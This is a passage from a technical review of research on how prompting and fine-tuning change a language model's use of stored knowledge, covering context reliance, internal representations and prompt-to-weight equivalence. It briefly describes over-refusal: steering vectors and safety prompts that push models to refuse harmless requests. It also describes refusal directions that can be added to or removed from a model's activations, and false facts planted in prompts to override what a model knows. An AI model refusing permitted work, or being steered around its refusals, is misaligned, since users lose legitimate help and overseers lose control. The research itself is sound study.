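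According to another theorem, the gap disappears as the test questions become less similar to the training data. Experiments broadly support this. When Gong and colleagues trained Llama on EntityQuestions and stopped early, the gap was 9.0 points on new types of question from that dataset, 4.4 on PopQA and 0.9 on MMLU. But after convergence, it was larger on PopQA (8.3) than on EntityQuestions (7.7), which is more similar to the training data. In both cases, the model used its new weights on every question, but the choice of training facts made little difference on questions very different from the training data.

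Gong and colleagues say that they built the framework from their observations and that it doesn't fully explain the results on MMLU and biographies. They suggest that MMLU's varied question formats and the open-endedness of biographies produce more complicated patterns. The graph is useful for picturing why examples can help one model more than another, but it adds little independent evidence that they will.

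### A larger model and disguised names

Gong and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) on facts they had deliberately hidden from it. They took questions the model could answer, inserted a dollar sign and an ampersand at fixed places in the names, and kept the altered questions it then got wrong. They used LoRA to train one copy of the model on ordinary questions and another on altered ones, and tested each copy on new questions of the kind it was trained on.

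At early stopping, the copy trained on ordinary names scored 83.11% and the copy trained on altered names scored 44.73%. A new prompt then told both copies to ignore the special characters, write out the cleaned question and answer it step by step. The scores rose to 86.72% and 84.08%.

The second copy evidently still had the facts stored under the ordinary names, and one instruction was enough to connect the altered names to those facts. Gong and colleagues point out that this works differently from their few-shot prompts, because the instruction gives the model explicit directions for turning one form of a name into the other.

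But the original gap of 38 points doesn't measure damage from fine-tuning. The two copies answered different questions, and the team had chosen altered questions that the original model got wrong. Training on altered names therefore raised accuracy on such questions from about zero to 44.73%. Measuring damage would have required asking the second copy about ordinary names. The test shows that a prompt can help a model use knowledge that training on 2,000 examples had only partly connected to the altered names.

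### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

A prompt can help a model recall stored knowledge, but it can also contain text that contradicts that knowledge, as when a search system retrieves a report newer than the training data. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied how instruction tuning affects a model's tendency to answer from the text in such cases, which they call context reliance.

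Context reliance isn't the same as factuality. The supplied texts in their tests were false, so a model that followed them gave more false answers, judged against the world. The tests measure whether a text can override stored knowledge, which is useful when the text is right. They used three kinds of conflict:

- passages about invented events, such as an earthquake in 2030 after which Afghanistan moves its capital from Kabul to Herat;
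- biographies of 500 real people with some of the details swapped;
- famous phrases with a new ending, where the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy".

The team fine-tuned Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral models, each with about 7 billion weights, on three common instruction datasets and tested them every 50 updates. In each case, context reliance rose and then fell. When they trained Llama 2 on the TULU dataset, its accuracy rose from 40% to almost 90% on the invented events and from 40% to 70% on the phrases before declining on both. Their summary figure for the same model rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%.

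Average scores on standard tests of maths, reasoning, factual knowledge and reading kept improving long after context reliance started to fall. A developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. Context reliance often peaked well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, so repeated training on the same examples can't be the cause of the decline.

Goyal and colleagues then added an instruction to answer only from the supplied text, but reliance on that text still fell with fine-tuning in much the same way. Here fine-tuning weakened the effect of both the text and the instruction to use it.

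### The examples that cause the decline

Context reliance rose and fell even for facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so memorising training facts that contradict the test passages doesn't fully explain the fall. Goyal and colleagues removed every example that named a country or capital, about 5% of the data, from Alpaca, another of the instruction datasets. When they tested the model on false texts about capitals, context reliance still rose and fell.

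The same pattern appeared when the team kept only the examples that came with a text to read, about 30% of Alpaca, so a shortage of such examples probably doesn't explain it. It appeared even with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

The result depended on whether the model could answer without the passage. If a question asks which instrument Einstein played and the passage says he loved the violin, the model may be able to answer from its training alone. If the question is about an unknown person called Emmy, the model needs the passage. Goyal and colleagues call the second kind of example context-critical.

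They measured how well the model could predict each answer without the accompanying text, then removed the most predictable quarter of the data. Fine-tuning on the filtered Alpaca data barely reduced context reliance, and fine-tuning on the filtered SQuAD data didn't reduce it at all. This is their best evidence on the cause, because the decline disappeared almost entirely even though most of the reading examples remained. Filtering Alpaca did lower scores on the standard tests compared with training on all of it.

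### How attention moves to the text and back

Goyal and colleagues explain the timing with a one-layer transformer much like the one in Ghosal and colleagues' proof, but with a context token added to the subject and question tokens. An input might be Bangkok, Thailand and "capital". As before, each token's scores for the possible answers count in proportion to the attention it receives. Training goes through two phases:

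1. At first, the model does badly on the context-critical examples, so they produce the largest updates. These raise attention to the context and lower attention to the subject.
2. Once the model can answer those examples, the remaining error comes mostly from examples whose answer it also knows. For these, the subject predicts the answer better than the context does, so the updates move attention back to the subject.

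Suppose a prompt says that the capital of France is Lyon. In this invented example, that statement gives "Lyon" a score of 4, and the word "France" gives "Paris" a score of 4. If 0.6 of the model's attention goes to the statement and 0.3 to "France", the weighted scores are 2.4 for "Lyon" and 1.2 for "Paris", so the model answers "Lyon". If later training swaps the two weights, the model answers "Paris". Its stored association between France and Paris is the same in both cases.

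The proof covers only two training steps at a suitable learning rate, with the value matrix frozen and at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. In Llama 2, average attention to the text also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about this. In a deep network, information from the text soon spreads into the vectors of other tokens, so attention to the text's own positions is only a rough measure of the text's influence.

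Ghosal and colleagues argue that training on well-known facts protects recall by raising the model's attention to the subject. Goyal and colleagues argue that the same shift makes the model ignore text about the subject supplied in the prompt. In theory, then, data that improves answers to plain questions might make a retrieval system less likely to use a correction.

In this theory, as in Ghosal and colleagues', fine-tuning acts through attention. Here it changes how much attention later prompts receive.

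### Attempts to keep the prompt effective

Adding examples in which the text contradicts a known fact should counter the second phase, because the subject then predicts the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues added such examples to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size. Context reliance improved on the altered biographies, which resembled the added data, but not on the famous phrases. Accuracy on SQuAD, where the texts are true, fell from 76% to 62%. For TULU, they added examples equal to only 1% of its size, which helped little and did no significant harm.

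They also tried training only the query and key matrices, to stop the value matrices from learning more facts. The model then relied more on context for the invented events but not for the biographies or phrases, and this restriction can lower scores on standard tests.

*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, linking the loss to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. An earlier version (2024) reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on information from the user, which supports its hypothesis that models learn to give the user's words less weight. Adding an indicator to the examples that do depend on this information improved performance on tasks that also require it. Fine-tuning can thus teach a model to respond to a signal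 in a later prompt.

### Tests on newer models

Recent comparisons of released models confirm that instruction tuning can make a model rely less on the text in its prompt, but the wording of that text matters a great deal. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model received a false fact, either in one short sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a longer passage that also described his supposed NBA career. The table shows how often the models followed the false text.

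| Model | Short sentence, base → tuned | Longer passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100.0% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

The tuned models rejected most of the bare false statements but accepted nearly all the detailed ones. They also more often declined to give either answer. For Gemma, the number of such replies to the short sentences rose from 0 to 48, out of 870 prompts.

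These results seem to conflict with Goyal and colleagues' finding that reliance on coherent passages also falls, but the tests differ in difficulty. The longer passages about Messi repeat the false claim, including at the end, while Goyal and colleagues varied the answer's position in the text. Pandere and colleagues also compared only finished models, so they couldn't see whether context reliance had peaked during training.

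They searched the models for the attention heads that most affected the choice between the two answers. Between 60% and 82% of the important heads found in either the base or the tuned version appeared in both. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the text cut the base models' rate of following it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads in similar layers made almost no difference. Instruction tuning seems to have changed how strongly existing heads act, without building a new mechanism. At least part of the effect is therefore in attention, but the search concentrated on heads, so the feed-forward layers could also have changed.

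Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested a wider range of wordings. They expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested each model only on facts it knew. Across 16 models, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were more persuasive than average, while reports of someone else's belief and hesitant claims were less persuasive. Instruction-tuned models generally followed the false claims less than base models did, but Qwen3 with 8 billion weights followed them about 18% more after tuning. The effect therefore depends on the model's training, and fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a prompt.

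In other tests, models almost always follow a single text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so at least 94% of the time when the prompt didn't also bring up their own stored answer. A low score on tests that use a bare contradiction is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a convincing document.

### Training a model to weigh the two sources

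Whether a model should rely more on its context depends on whether the context or the model's stored knowledge is right. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes training that strengthens stored knowledge against misleading retrieved texts. When the retrieved texts were wrong but the model could answer the question without them, this training improved accuracy by an average of 22.89% over a comparable method.

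Prompts involve the same choice between relying on a supplied text and relying on stored knowledge. *Task Matters* reports that repeating a text or adding an explanation makes models rely more on the text. This helps when the text is all the model needs and hurts when the task also requires stored knowledge. Some questions require both, such as what would follow if Paris were in Italy. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (2025) argues that methods which simply force a model to follow the text may work poorly on such questions.

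A developer who trusts a document can put it in both the prompt and the model's weights. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares supplying a document as text, converting it into weight changes, and doing both. When the documents contradicted the models' existing knowledge, doing both gave the highest accuracy for every model. Weight changes alone shifted answers towards the document, but they were less reliable than the text when an answer required an exact name.

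## Do prompted and fine-tuned models handle the same question in the same way internally?

Prompted and fine-tuned models often handle the same question differently. Five solved examples in the prompt can raise a model's exam score about as much as fine-tuning does, but the two methods leave the model's internal vectors arranged differently. The examples mostly affect the early layers, while fine-tuning mostly affects the later ones. The difference is smaller in a larger model, and the choice of examples may account for part of it.

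Other experiments compare a model before and after the general training that turns it into an assistant. This training largely preserves how the model represents whether a statement is true, but changes the representation linked to refusing harmful requests. All of this evidence is about where a change occurs and what kind of change it is, and reveals little about how broad the change is.

### Five examples or fine-tuning on the same exam

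Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on MMLU, where the model answers each question with A, B, C or D. They prompted the model by putting up to five solved examples before each question. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,439 other MMLU questions (1,065 for the two smaller Llama 2 models), then tested it without examples. They aimed for about the same accuracy with both methods and mostly achieved it. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

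| Model | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 62.1 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 75.0 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 55.9 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 37.5 | 45.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 65.5 | 68.8 | 71.1 |

For 9,181 of the questions, from 57 subjects, they recorded the vector of the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer, at every layer. Each layer therefore gives 9,181 points, one per question, and the team looked for groups among them in four steps:

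1. They estimated how many directions the points really vary in. Each vector has thousands of numbers, but the estimate never went much above 20.
2. They measured how crowded the space is around each point, using the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour. A short distance means high density.
3. They treated any point denser than all its neighbours as the peak of a cluster, and assigned every other point to the same cluster as its nearest denser neighbour.
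4. They merged two clusters if the dip in density between their peaks was small enough to be due to chance.

The clustering method doesn't use the subjects or the answers, and nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Doimo and colleagues could therefore check whether the clusters matched the subjects or the answer letters.

They measured the match with the Adjusted Rand Index, which works on pairs of questions. A pair counts as an agreement if the two questions share both a cluster and a subject, or share neither. The index is

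(agreements − agreements expected by chance) / (all pairs − agreements expected by chance)

The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Suppose there are three anatomy questions and three law questions, and the clustering wrongly puts one anatomy question with the law questions. The clusters and the subjects then agree on 10 of the 15 pairs of questions, compared with an average of 7.6 by chance. The index is (10 − 7.6)/(15 − 7.6), or about 0.32. Misplacing one question out of six lowers the index from 1 to 0.32, so a value of 0.3 can still mean that the clusters reflect the subjects quite well.

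### Subjects in the early layers

Without examples, the match between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27 in both Llama 3 models and in Mistral. With five examples, it rose to 0.82 in the smaller Llama 3, 0.72 in the larger one and 0.63 in Mistral. In the smaller Llama 3, this happened in the third or fourth of 32 layers. There, more than 80% of the questions in each of 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject.

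Related subjects also had neighbouring clusters, with medicine and biology in one group, for example, and mathematics, physics and chemistry in another. The fine-tuned model's early layers looked much more like those of the original model without examples, with fewer than 40 clusters, some of which mixed many subjects.

Text shared between prompts might explain Doimo and colleagues' results more simply than their own conclusion, that relevant examples help a model identify the subject earlier and more accurately. They drew the examples from a pool with only five per subject, so every five-example prompt about anatomy contains the same five anatomy questions, in varying order. Two anatomy prompts therefore share most of their text with each other, but very little with a law prompt. The last token attends to all this text, so its vector might differ by subject even if the examples did not change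 how the model processed the final question.

Several results suggest that shared text doesn't fully explain the clusters. The original model formed some subject clusters even without examples in the prompt. The chemistry and physics clusters are also close together. Similar vocabulary could explain this, but identical text can't, because different subjects don't share examples. If clusters only tracked identical text, there could be up to 285 of them for prompts with one example, since each of the 57 subjects has five possible examples. With examples in the prompt, the smaller Llama 3 formed about 60 to 70 clusters, close to the number of subjects, though the merging step may have hidden some smaller ones.

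The team varied the number of examples, the model and the threshold for merging clusters. With a much stricter threshold, the five-example prompts still gave an index of about 0.8, while the index for the other two versions of the model fell almost to zero. They also repeated the analysis on about 6,700 questions from other datasets, with similar results. These checks show that the pattern is robust, but they don't separate the effect of identifying a subject from the effect of repeating the same text. The team could have separated them by using five new examples for each question, or examples from the wrong subject, but they report neither test.

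How clearly a model groups questions by subject also seems to have little to do with its accuracy. In the smaller Llama 3, the index more than tripled while accuracy rose by three points. With five examples, the smallest Llama 2 had an index of 0.76, higher than that of the largest Llama 3, but it answered only 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for the largest Llama 3.

### Answers in the later layers

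Around the middle of the network, 10 to 20 larger clusters replaced the many small ones. Fine-tuning had more effect here. In the fine-tuned versions of the smaller Llama 3 and Mistral, four or five large clusters held most of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in each cluster had the same answer letter. When the smaller Llama 3 was instead given five examples in the prompt, one cluster held about 70% of the questions, and their answer letters were mixed.

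| Model | Match with subjects, early layers, five examples | Match with letters, later layers, five examples | Match with letters, later layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | About 0.20 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | About 0.45 |

It may seem odd that a model can get 65% of the questions right while its clusters hardly match the letters at all. The model needs only to put each vector on the correct side of a boundary between letters. If most vectors are close to the boundary, the questions answered A and those answered B form one continuous mass with no dip in the middle. As the model becomes more confident, the vectors move away from the boundary and separate clusters appear. The later-layer index therefore partly measures confidence. (The paper is also inconsistent about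 the letters, describing them in one place as the dataset's answers and in another as the model's predictions.)

The larger Llama 3 formed letter clusters whether it was prompted or fine-tuned. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two methods produce more similar representations as models become larger and more accurate. Their evidence comes mainly from one model, though the largest Llama 2 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Current frontier models may not show the contrast found in the smaller models.

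The team compared each question's nearest neighbours before and after training to find where fine-tuning had changed the vectors most. In the smaller Llama 3 and Mistral, the share of neighbours that stayed the same fell from about 50% at layer 13 to about 30% at layer 17, and remained low after that. They propose giving the later layers more of LoRA's trainable parameters. But the later vectors could change most even if training had changed the weights evenly, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it and small early changes can add up. Experiments that train one part of the network at a time, like those of Kaplan and colleagues, are a better test of which weights matter.

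### The same examples in the prompt or in training

Doimo and colleagues used five examples for prompting and more than a thousand for fine-tuning. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used the same examples in the same order for both. Their task was to classify pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which doesn't test factual knowledge. A straight line divides the 10,000 possible pairs into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". The model, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, received up to 200 examples of each class, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

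Both methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs with similar numbers of examples, but the models made different errors. With examples in its prompt, the model tended to judge a pair by which number was larger, even when the true line ran at another angle. It also tended to repeat the label of an example that shared one of the two numbers. The fine-tuned model had biases too, but it had a weaker tendency to compare the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues attribute these biases to pre-training and think fine-tuning may weaken them.

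The order of the examples could also mislead the prompted model. When the two labels strictly alternated, it gave the first label to every new question, including questions whose correct answers were in the prompt under the other label. It apparently continued the pattern of labels and ignored the numbers. More complicated patterns had little or no effect.

Confavreux and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the internal vectors for every pair of inputs at each layer. The early layers looked similar under both methods. By the middle layers of the fully fine-tuned model, the vectors had collapsed into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. The prompted model's vectors remained varied, so they still carried information about the particular numbers. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3 (8 billion weights).

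This experiment avoids the problem by putting the same 400 examples before every question about a number pair, so differences in the surrounding text couldn't have kept the prompted model's vectors apart.

The collapse began as the fine-tuned model learned the task and seemed to continue after its accuracy stopped improving. LoRA reduced the collapse, but the LoRA model's vectors still looked much more like the fully fine-tuned model's than the prompted model's. The fine-tuned model was also more confident than the prompted one, which is consistent with the sharper letter clusters on MMLU.

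Confavreux and colleagues suggest that discarding information irrelevant to the task could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well than prompting. For a factual question, the discarded information might include details about the subject that the model would need to answer a slightly different question. Neither team tested this, and the evidence is only a correlation between the shape of the vectors and the model's errors.

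### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two models with the same score may not answer the same questions correctly. The smaller Llama 3 got 65.1% of the MMLU questions right with five examples in its prompt, and 64.8% after fine-tuning. The questions that both versions got right could make up as little as 30% of the test. Doimo and colleagues report only the totals. Comparing the versions only on questions that both answered correctly would better test whether they reach the same answer in different ways.

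The methods also had little room to differ in accuracy. The smaller Llama 3 got 62.1% right without examples or fine-tuning, so most of its right answers probably came from knowledge and skills it could already use. The prompted and fine-tuned versions could still retrieve facts from the same places even though their vectors differ. The differences might lie in information that doesn't affect the answer, such as the text of the five examples.

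To show that an internal difference affects accuracy, an experimenter has to change it and measure the result. For instance, they could disrupt only the subject clusters and see whether accuracy falls. Neither team did this. Their results do show that a developer can't work out what has happened inside a model from its accuracy score, or conclude from a low similarity score alone that one method has damaged stored knowledge.

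### Moving vectors between a base model and its trained version

A more direct way to compare two models is to take an internal vector from one, put it into the other and see whether it still works. Du, Li and colleagues did this with base models and their post-trained versions in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). Post-training is the general fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, often in several stages. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion), using the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the finished "Instruct" version of each.

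They looked for the parts of the network involved in a fact with a method called causal tracing:

1. They gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its vector at every token and layer.
2. They gave it a false statement that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The model should call this false.
3. They ran the false statement again, but replaced one vector with the saved one from the true statement, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

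Repeating the last step for each token and layer produces a map of where a replacement has the most effect. In every version, the effect was largest at the subject, the object (here, the country) and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the base Llama's map correlated with those of its two trained versions at 0.979 to 0.998. One set contained facts taken from the supervised fine-tuning data, so the result also held for facts that appeared in that training.

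The correlations make the maps look more alike than they are, because Du and colleagues removed small differences by setting every value in the lower half of the 0-to-1 scale to zero before comparing the maps. Individual places still differed by up to 0.5.

Causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network. It doesn't show which weights store the fact, although the places it marks as important have been called "knowledge storage locations". Replacing the vectors for "Seattle" in an early layer with those for "Paris" is much like changing the word itself, so it should affect the output of any model that knows where both cities are. Fine-tuning could change many weights without changing the route the information takes.

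Du and colleagues also swapped vectors between the models. A vector from the base model almost always moved the trained model's answer towards "TRUE", as the trained model's own vector would, but a vector from the trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. The maps didn't show this difference. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

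This result also fits the finding that fine-tuning can hide facts without erasing them, since the trained model can still use the base model's vectors. But Du and colleagues used simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and models with ordinary post-training. They didn't test a model fine-tuned on thousands of unknown facts, where earlier experiments found the most damage.

### A direction for truth

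Du and colleagues also tested whether post-training changes how a model represents truth. To find a "truthfulness direction", they took the last-token vectors for many true statements and many false ones, averaged each group, and subtracted:

truthfulness direction = average vector for true statements − average vector for false statements

If the averages in a two-dimensional space were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would contain information about truth.

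To use the direction as a probe, the researchers multiplied a new statement's vector by it and converted the result into a probability that the statement is true. They could also steer the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" by adding the direction to its vectors, or from "TRUE" to "FALSE" by subtracting it. In each test, they found the direction using five sets of statements and tried it on a sixth.

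The table compares the effects of applying two directions to the Instruct version of Llama, one taken from that version and one from the base model. A steering score of 1 means the model becomes certain of the opposite answer, and 0 means no change.

| Statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
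| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the trained model's own, and results were similar for Mistral. The steering results are stronger evidence than the probe results because they show that the direction affects the answer rather than only correlating with it. Post-training therefore seems to reuse a representation that the base model already had.

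Training could leave the direction unchanged and still move a particular statement from the false side to the true side. Slocum and colleagues found something like this when probes classified most of their implanted facts as true, whether the facts were in the prompt or trained in. The tests also had the model judge finished statements, but a model can be good at recognising false statements and still produce one when it answers a question itself.

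A signal that survives post-training could be useful for abstention. Kapoor and colleagues trained a probe on a frozen model and found that it picked up information about the model's errors, so fine-tuning for abstention might only have to connect such information to the words "I don't know". However, Du and colleagues didn't test abstention, and a signal that a statement is false isn't quite the same as a signal that the model lacks the answer to a question.

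The researchers looked for the source of the change in confidence that post-training causes. They examined entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last feed-forward layer that make the model more or less confident without changing which token is most probable, much as the temperature setting does. In each comparison, they identified the ten clearest entropy neurons in the base model and in the post-trained model, and eight to ten were the same. These neurons also had very similar properties in both models, so they don't explain why the post-trained models' confidence differs.

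### Refusals and safety prompts

Refusal of harmful requests follows a different pattern. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in much the same way as the truthfulness direction, by comparing the average vectors for 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had very little similarity to that of either trained version.

They tested the directions by adding them to the models' vectors while the models answered 100 harmless requests. Without the added direction, none of the models below refused more than 2% of these requests. The table shows how often they refused with it.

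| Model answering the requests | Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Base | 59% |
| Llama with supervised fine-tuning | Its own | 100% |
| Llama with supervised fine-tuning | Base | 85% |
| Llama Instruct | Its own | 100% |
| Llama Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 98% |
| Llama Instruct | Base | 8% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct (9 billion) | Its own | 75% |
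| Gemma 2 Instruct (9 billion) | Base | 9% |

The base direction had almost no effect on either Instruct model, whereas the truthfulness direction had carried over almost perfectly. The supervised version of Llama, at 85%, is an exception. Du and colleagues suggest that this version was more inclined to refuse, so even a poorly matched direction was enough to make it refuse.

Some of the difference may come from the method. The researchers chose the most effective layer and token for each direction, and in Llama the token differed between the two versions. Vectors taken from different positions may differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. The base model also needed a different conversation template. But Gemma's directions both came from the last token and the same layer, and the base direction still failed, so position is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

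The base Llama already refused 21% of harmful requests, while the post-trained versions refused 98% or 99%. Post-training therefore strengthened an existing tendency, and apparently also changed how the model represents it internally.

The scoring identifies safety refusals only by opening phrases such as "I can't" or "I don't", so it also counts abstentions. Du and colleagues also didn't compare the refusal and truthfulness directions inside the same model. They found simple internal signals for both behaviours, but didn't show that a model uses the same signal when it declines for safety and when it lacks the answer.

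A prompt can also act on the refusal direction. A safety prompt is an instruction placed before a conversation that tells the model to avoid harmful answers. Du and colleagues report that Zheng, Yin and colleagues found, in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), that such prompts typically shift the vectors of users' requests in this direction, which training has linked to refusing. The prompts do this without changing any weights. The shift could make a model refuse some harmless requests, much as a cautious instruction to abstain can make it decline questions it could have answered.

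## Can every prompt be rewritten as a weight update?

For any single input, a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular small change to its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for that change in *Learning without training*. This equivalence is the strongest challenge to the idea that prompts and fine-tuning act on different parts of the network, because the weight change is in the feed-forward layers, where fine-tuning supposedly acts.

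However, each input needs a different weight update. To replace a prompt with one fixed update, a developer has to train the model to reproduce the prompt's effect, and the result is only approximate.

### Deriving the update

Without a prompt, a vector a enters a feed-forward layer at the last position of a question. With a prompt, the attention layer also brings in information from the prompt's tokens, and the vector becomes a + d. The feed-forward layer first multiplies its input by a matrix W, so with the prompt it computes W(a + d).

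If we remove the prompt, the vector is a again. We want an addition to the matrix, ΔW, that gives the same result as before:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = Wd. One solution is

ΔW = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the squared length of a, or aᵀa. To check it, multiply ΔW by a. This gives W d (aᵀa) / ‖a‖², which is Wd, as required. The formula works whenever a isn't zero. The rest of the feed-forward layer is nonlinear, but that doesn't matter, because it receives the same numbers as it did with the prompt.

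Other matrices also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It has rank one and has no effect on any vector at right angles to a.

A real transformer needs one more correction because each layer adds its update to the incoming vector (the residual connection). That vector is a + d with the prompt but only a without it, so the output without the prompt is still short by d after the change to W. Adding d to the layer's output bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds at the end, corrects this.

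Most models also rescale the vector before it enters the feed-forward layer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) shows that the formula still works if it uses the rescaled vectors. The paper also extends the formula to every token position, though each position needs its own update.

In a deep network, the same steps apply to each layer in turn. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the model must infer a linear rule from example pairs. The outputs with the prompt and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

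### One update and three questions

An example shows why a prompt still isn't a fixed change to the model. Suppose W doubles the first number of a vector and leaves the second alone. For question 1, a is (1, 0) and the prompt adds d = (0, 2), so W turns (1, 2) into (2, 2). The formula gives a ΔW that adds twice the input's first number to the output's second number. Without the prompt, W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (2, 2) as well.

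The table shows what happens if we keep that update and ask two more questions.

| Question | Vector without the prompt | What the prompt adds | Output with the prompt | Output with the update instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |

The prompt helps with question 2, but the update has no effect on it because the vector for question 2 is at right angles to the one for question 1. The update does change the output for question 3, even though the prompt is irrelevant to that question.

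Another matrix could handle both questions 1 and 2 by adding twice the sum of the input numbers to the second number. For question 3, however, it would add 4 when the right change is zero. One fixed matrix can reproduce the prompt's effect on every question only if Wd depends linearly on a, and there is no reason to expect that with softmax attention.

An update calculated for vector a shifts the output for another vector b by Wd × (a · b) / ‖a‖². The same kind of overlap, measured here by a · b, lets a new fact about Bergadena disturb an old one about Milan in Kaplan and colleagues' model of memory. Making the update permanent would therefore risk the same kind of interference as ordinary fine-tuning. Even a single answer needs many updates, because each token the model writes creates a new input.

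Dherin and colleagues also looked for a fixed update that comes close to matching the prompt's effect. They calculated the exact updates for up to 100 questions with the same prompt, then found the single matrix that fitted them best. As they used more questions, the error of the model with this update approached that of the model with the prompt, when both were tested on 100 new questions. But the model was a one-layer transformer doing linear regression, so the result gives little evidence of how well the method would preserve a document full of facts.

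The exact result is also limited evidence about mechanism, because the algebra works for any change in the vector. If someone replaces "Paris" with "Seattle" in a question, the formula can express the difference as a weight update, even though editing a question is not fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues stress that the network never computes the update, and that the formula would still hold if a different kind of layer replaced attention.

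So the result undermines a strict distinction between prompting and fine-tuning based on where each acts in the model, since the same output could come from either a prompt or a change to the feed-forward weights. The two methods still behave differently across questions.

### Is in-context learning a kind of gradient descent?

Earlier researchers made the bolder claim that a model reading examples in its prompt is in effect training on them. The clearest case is linear regression, which von Oswald and colleagues analysed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022).

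Suppose a prompt gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the output for 3. One way to answer is to train a tiny model that predicts w × input, starting from w = 0. A step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, raises w by

0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

The tiny model now predicts 3, which is halfway to the right answer of 6.

An attention head without softmax can get the same number and leave its weights alone. It uses each example's input as a key, each example's output as a value, and the new input as the query:

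0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

The two sums contain the same terms, but training adds up the examples before applying the result to the question, while attention compares the question with each example before adding up the results. Von Oswald and colleagues report that transformers trained on such problems learned weights that match this construction.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models. They describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which the examples produce "meta-gradients" that attention applies to the original model. They compared prompting with real fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks and found similar behaviour in several respects, though their mathematics also leaves out softmax.

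Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the evidence doesn't carry over to ordinary pre-trained models. It is one thing to show that some transformer can carry out gradient descent on its prompt, and another to show that models trained on natural text do so. They make several objections:

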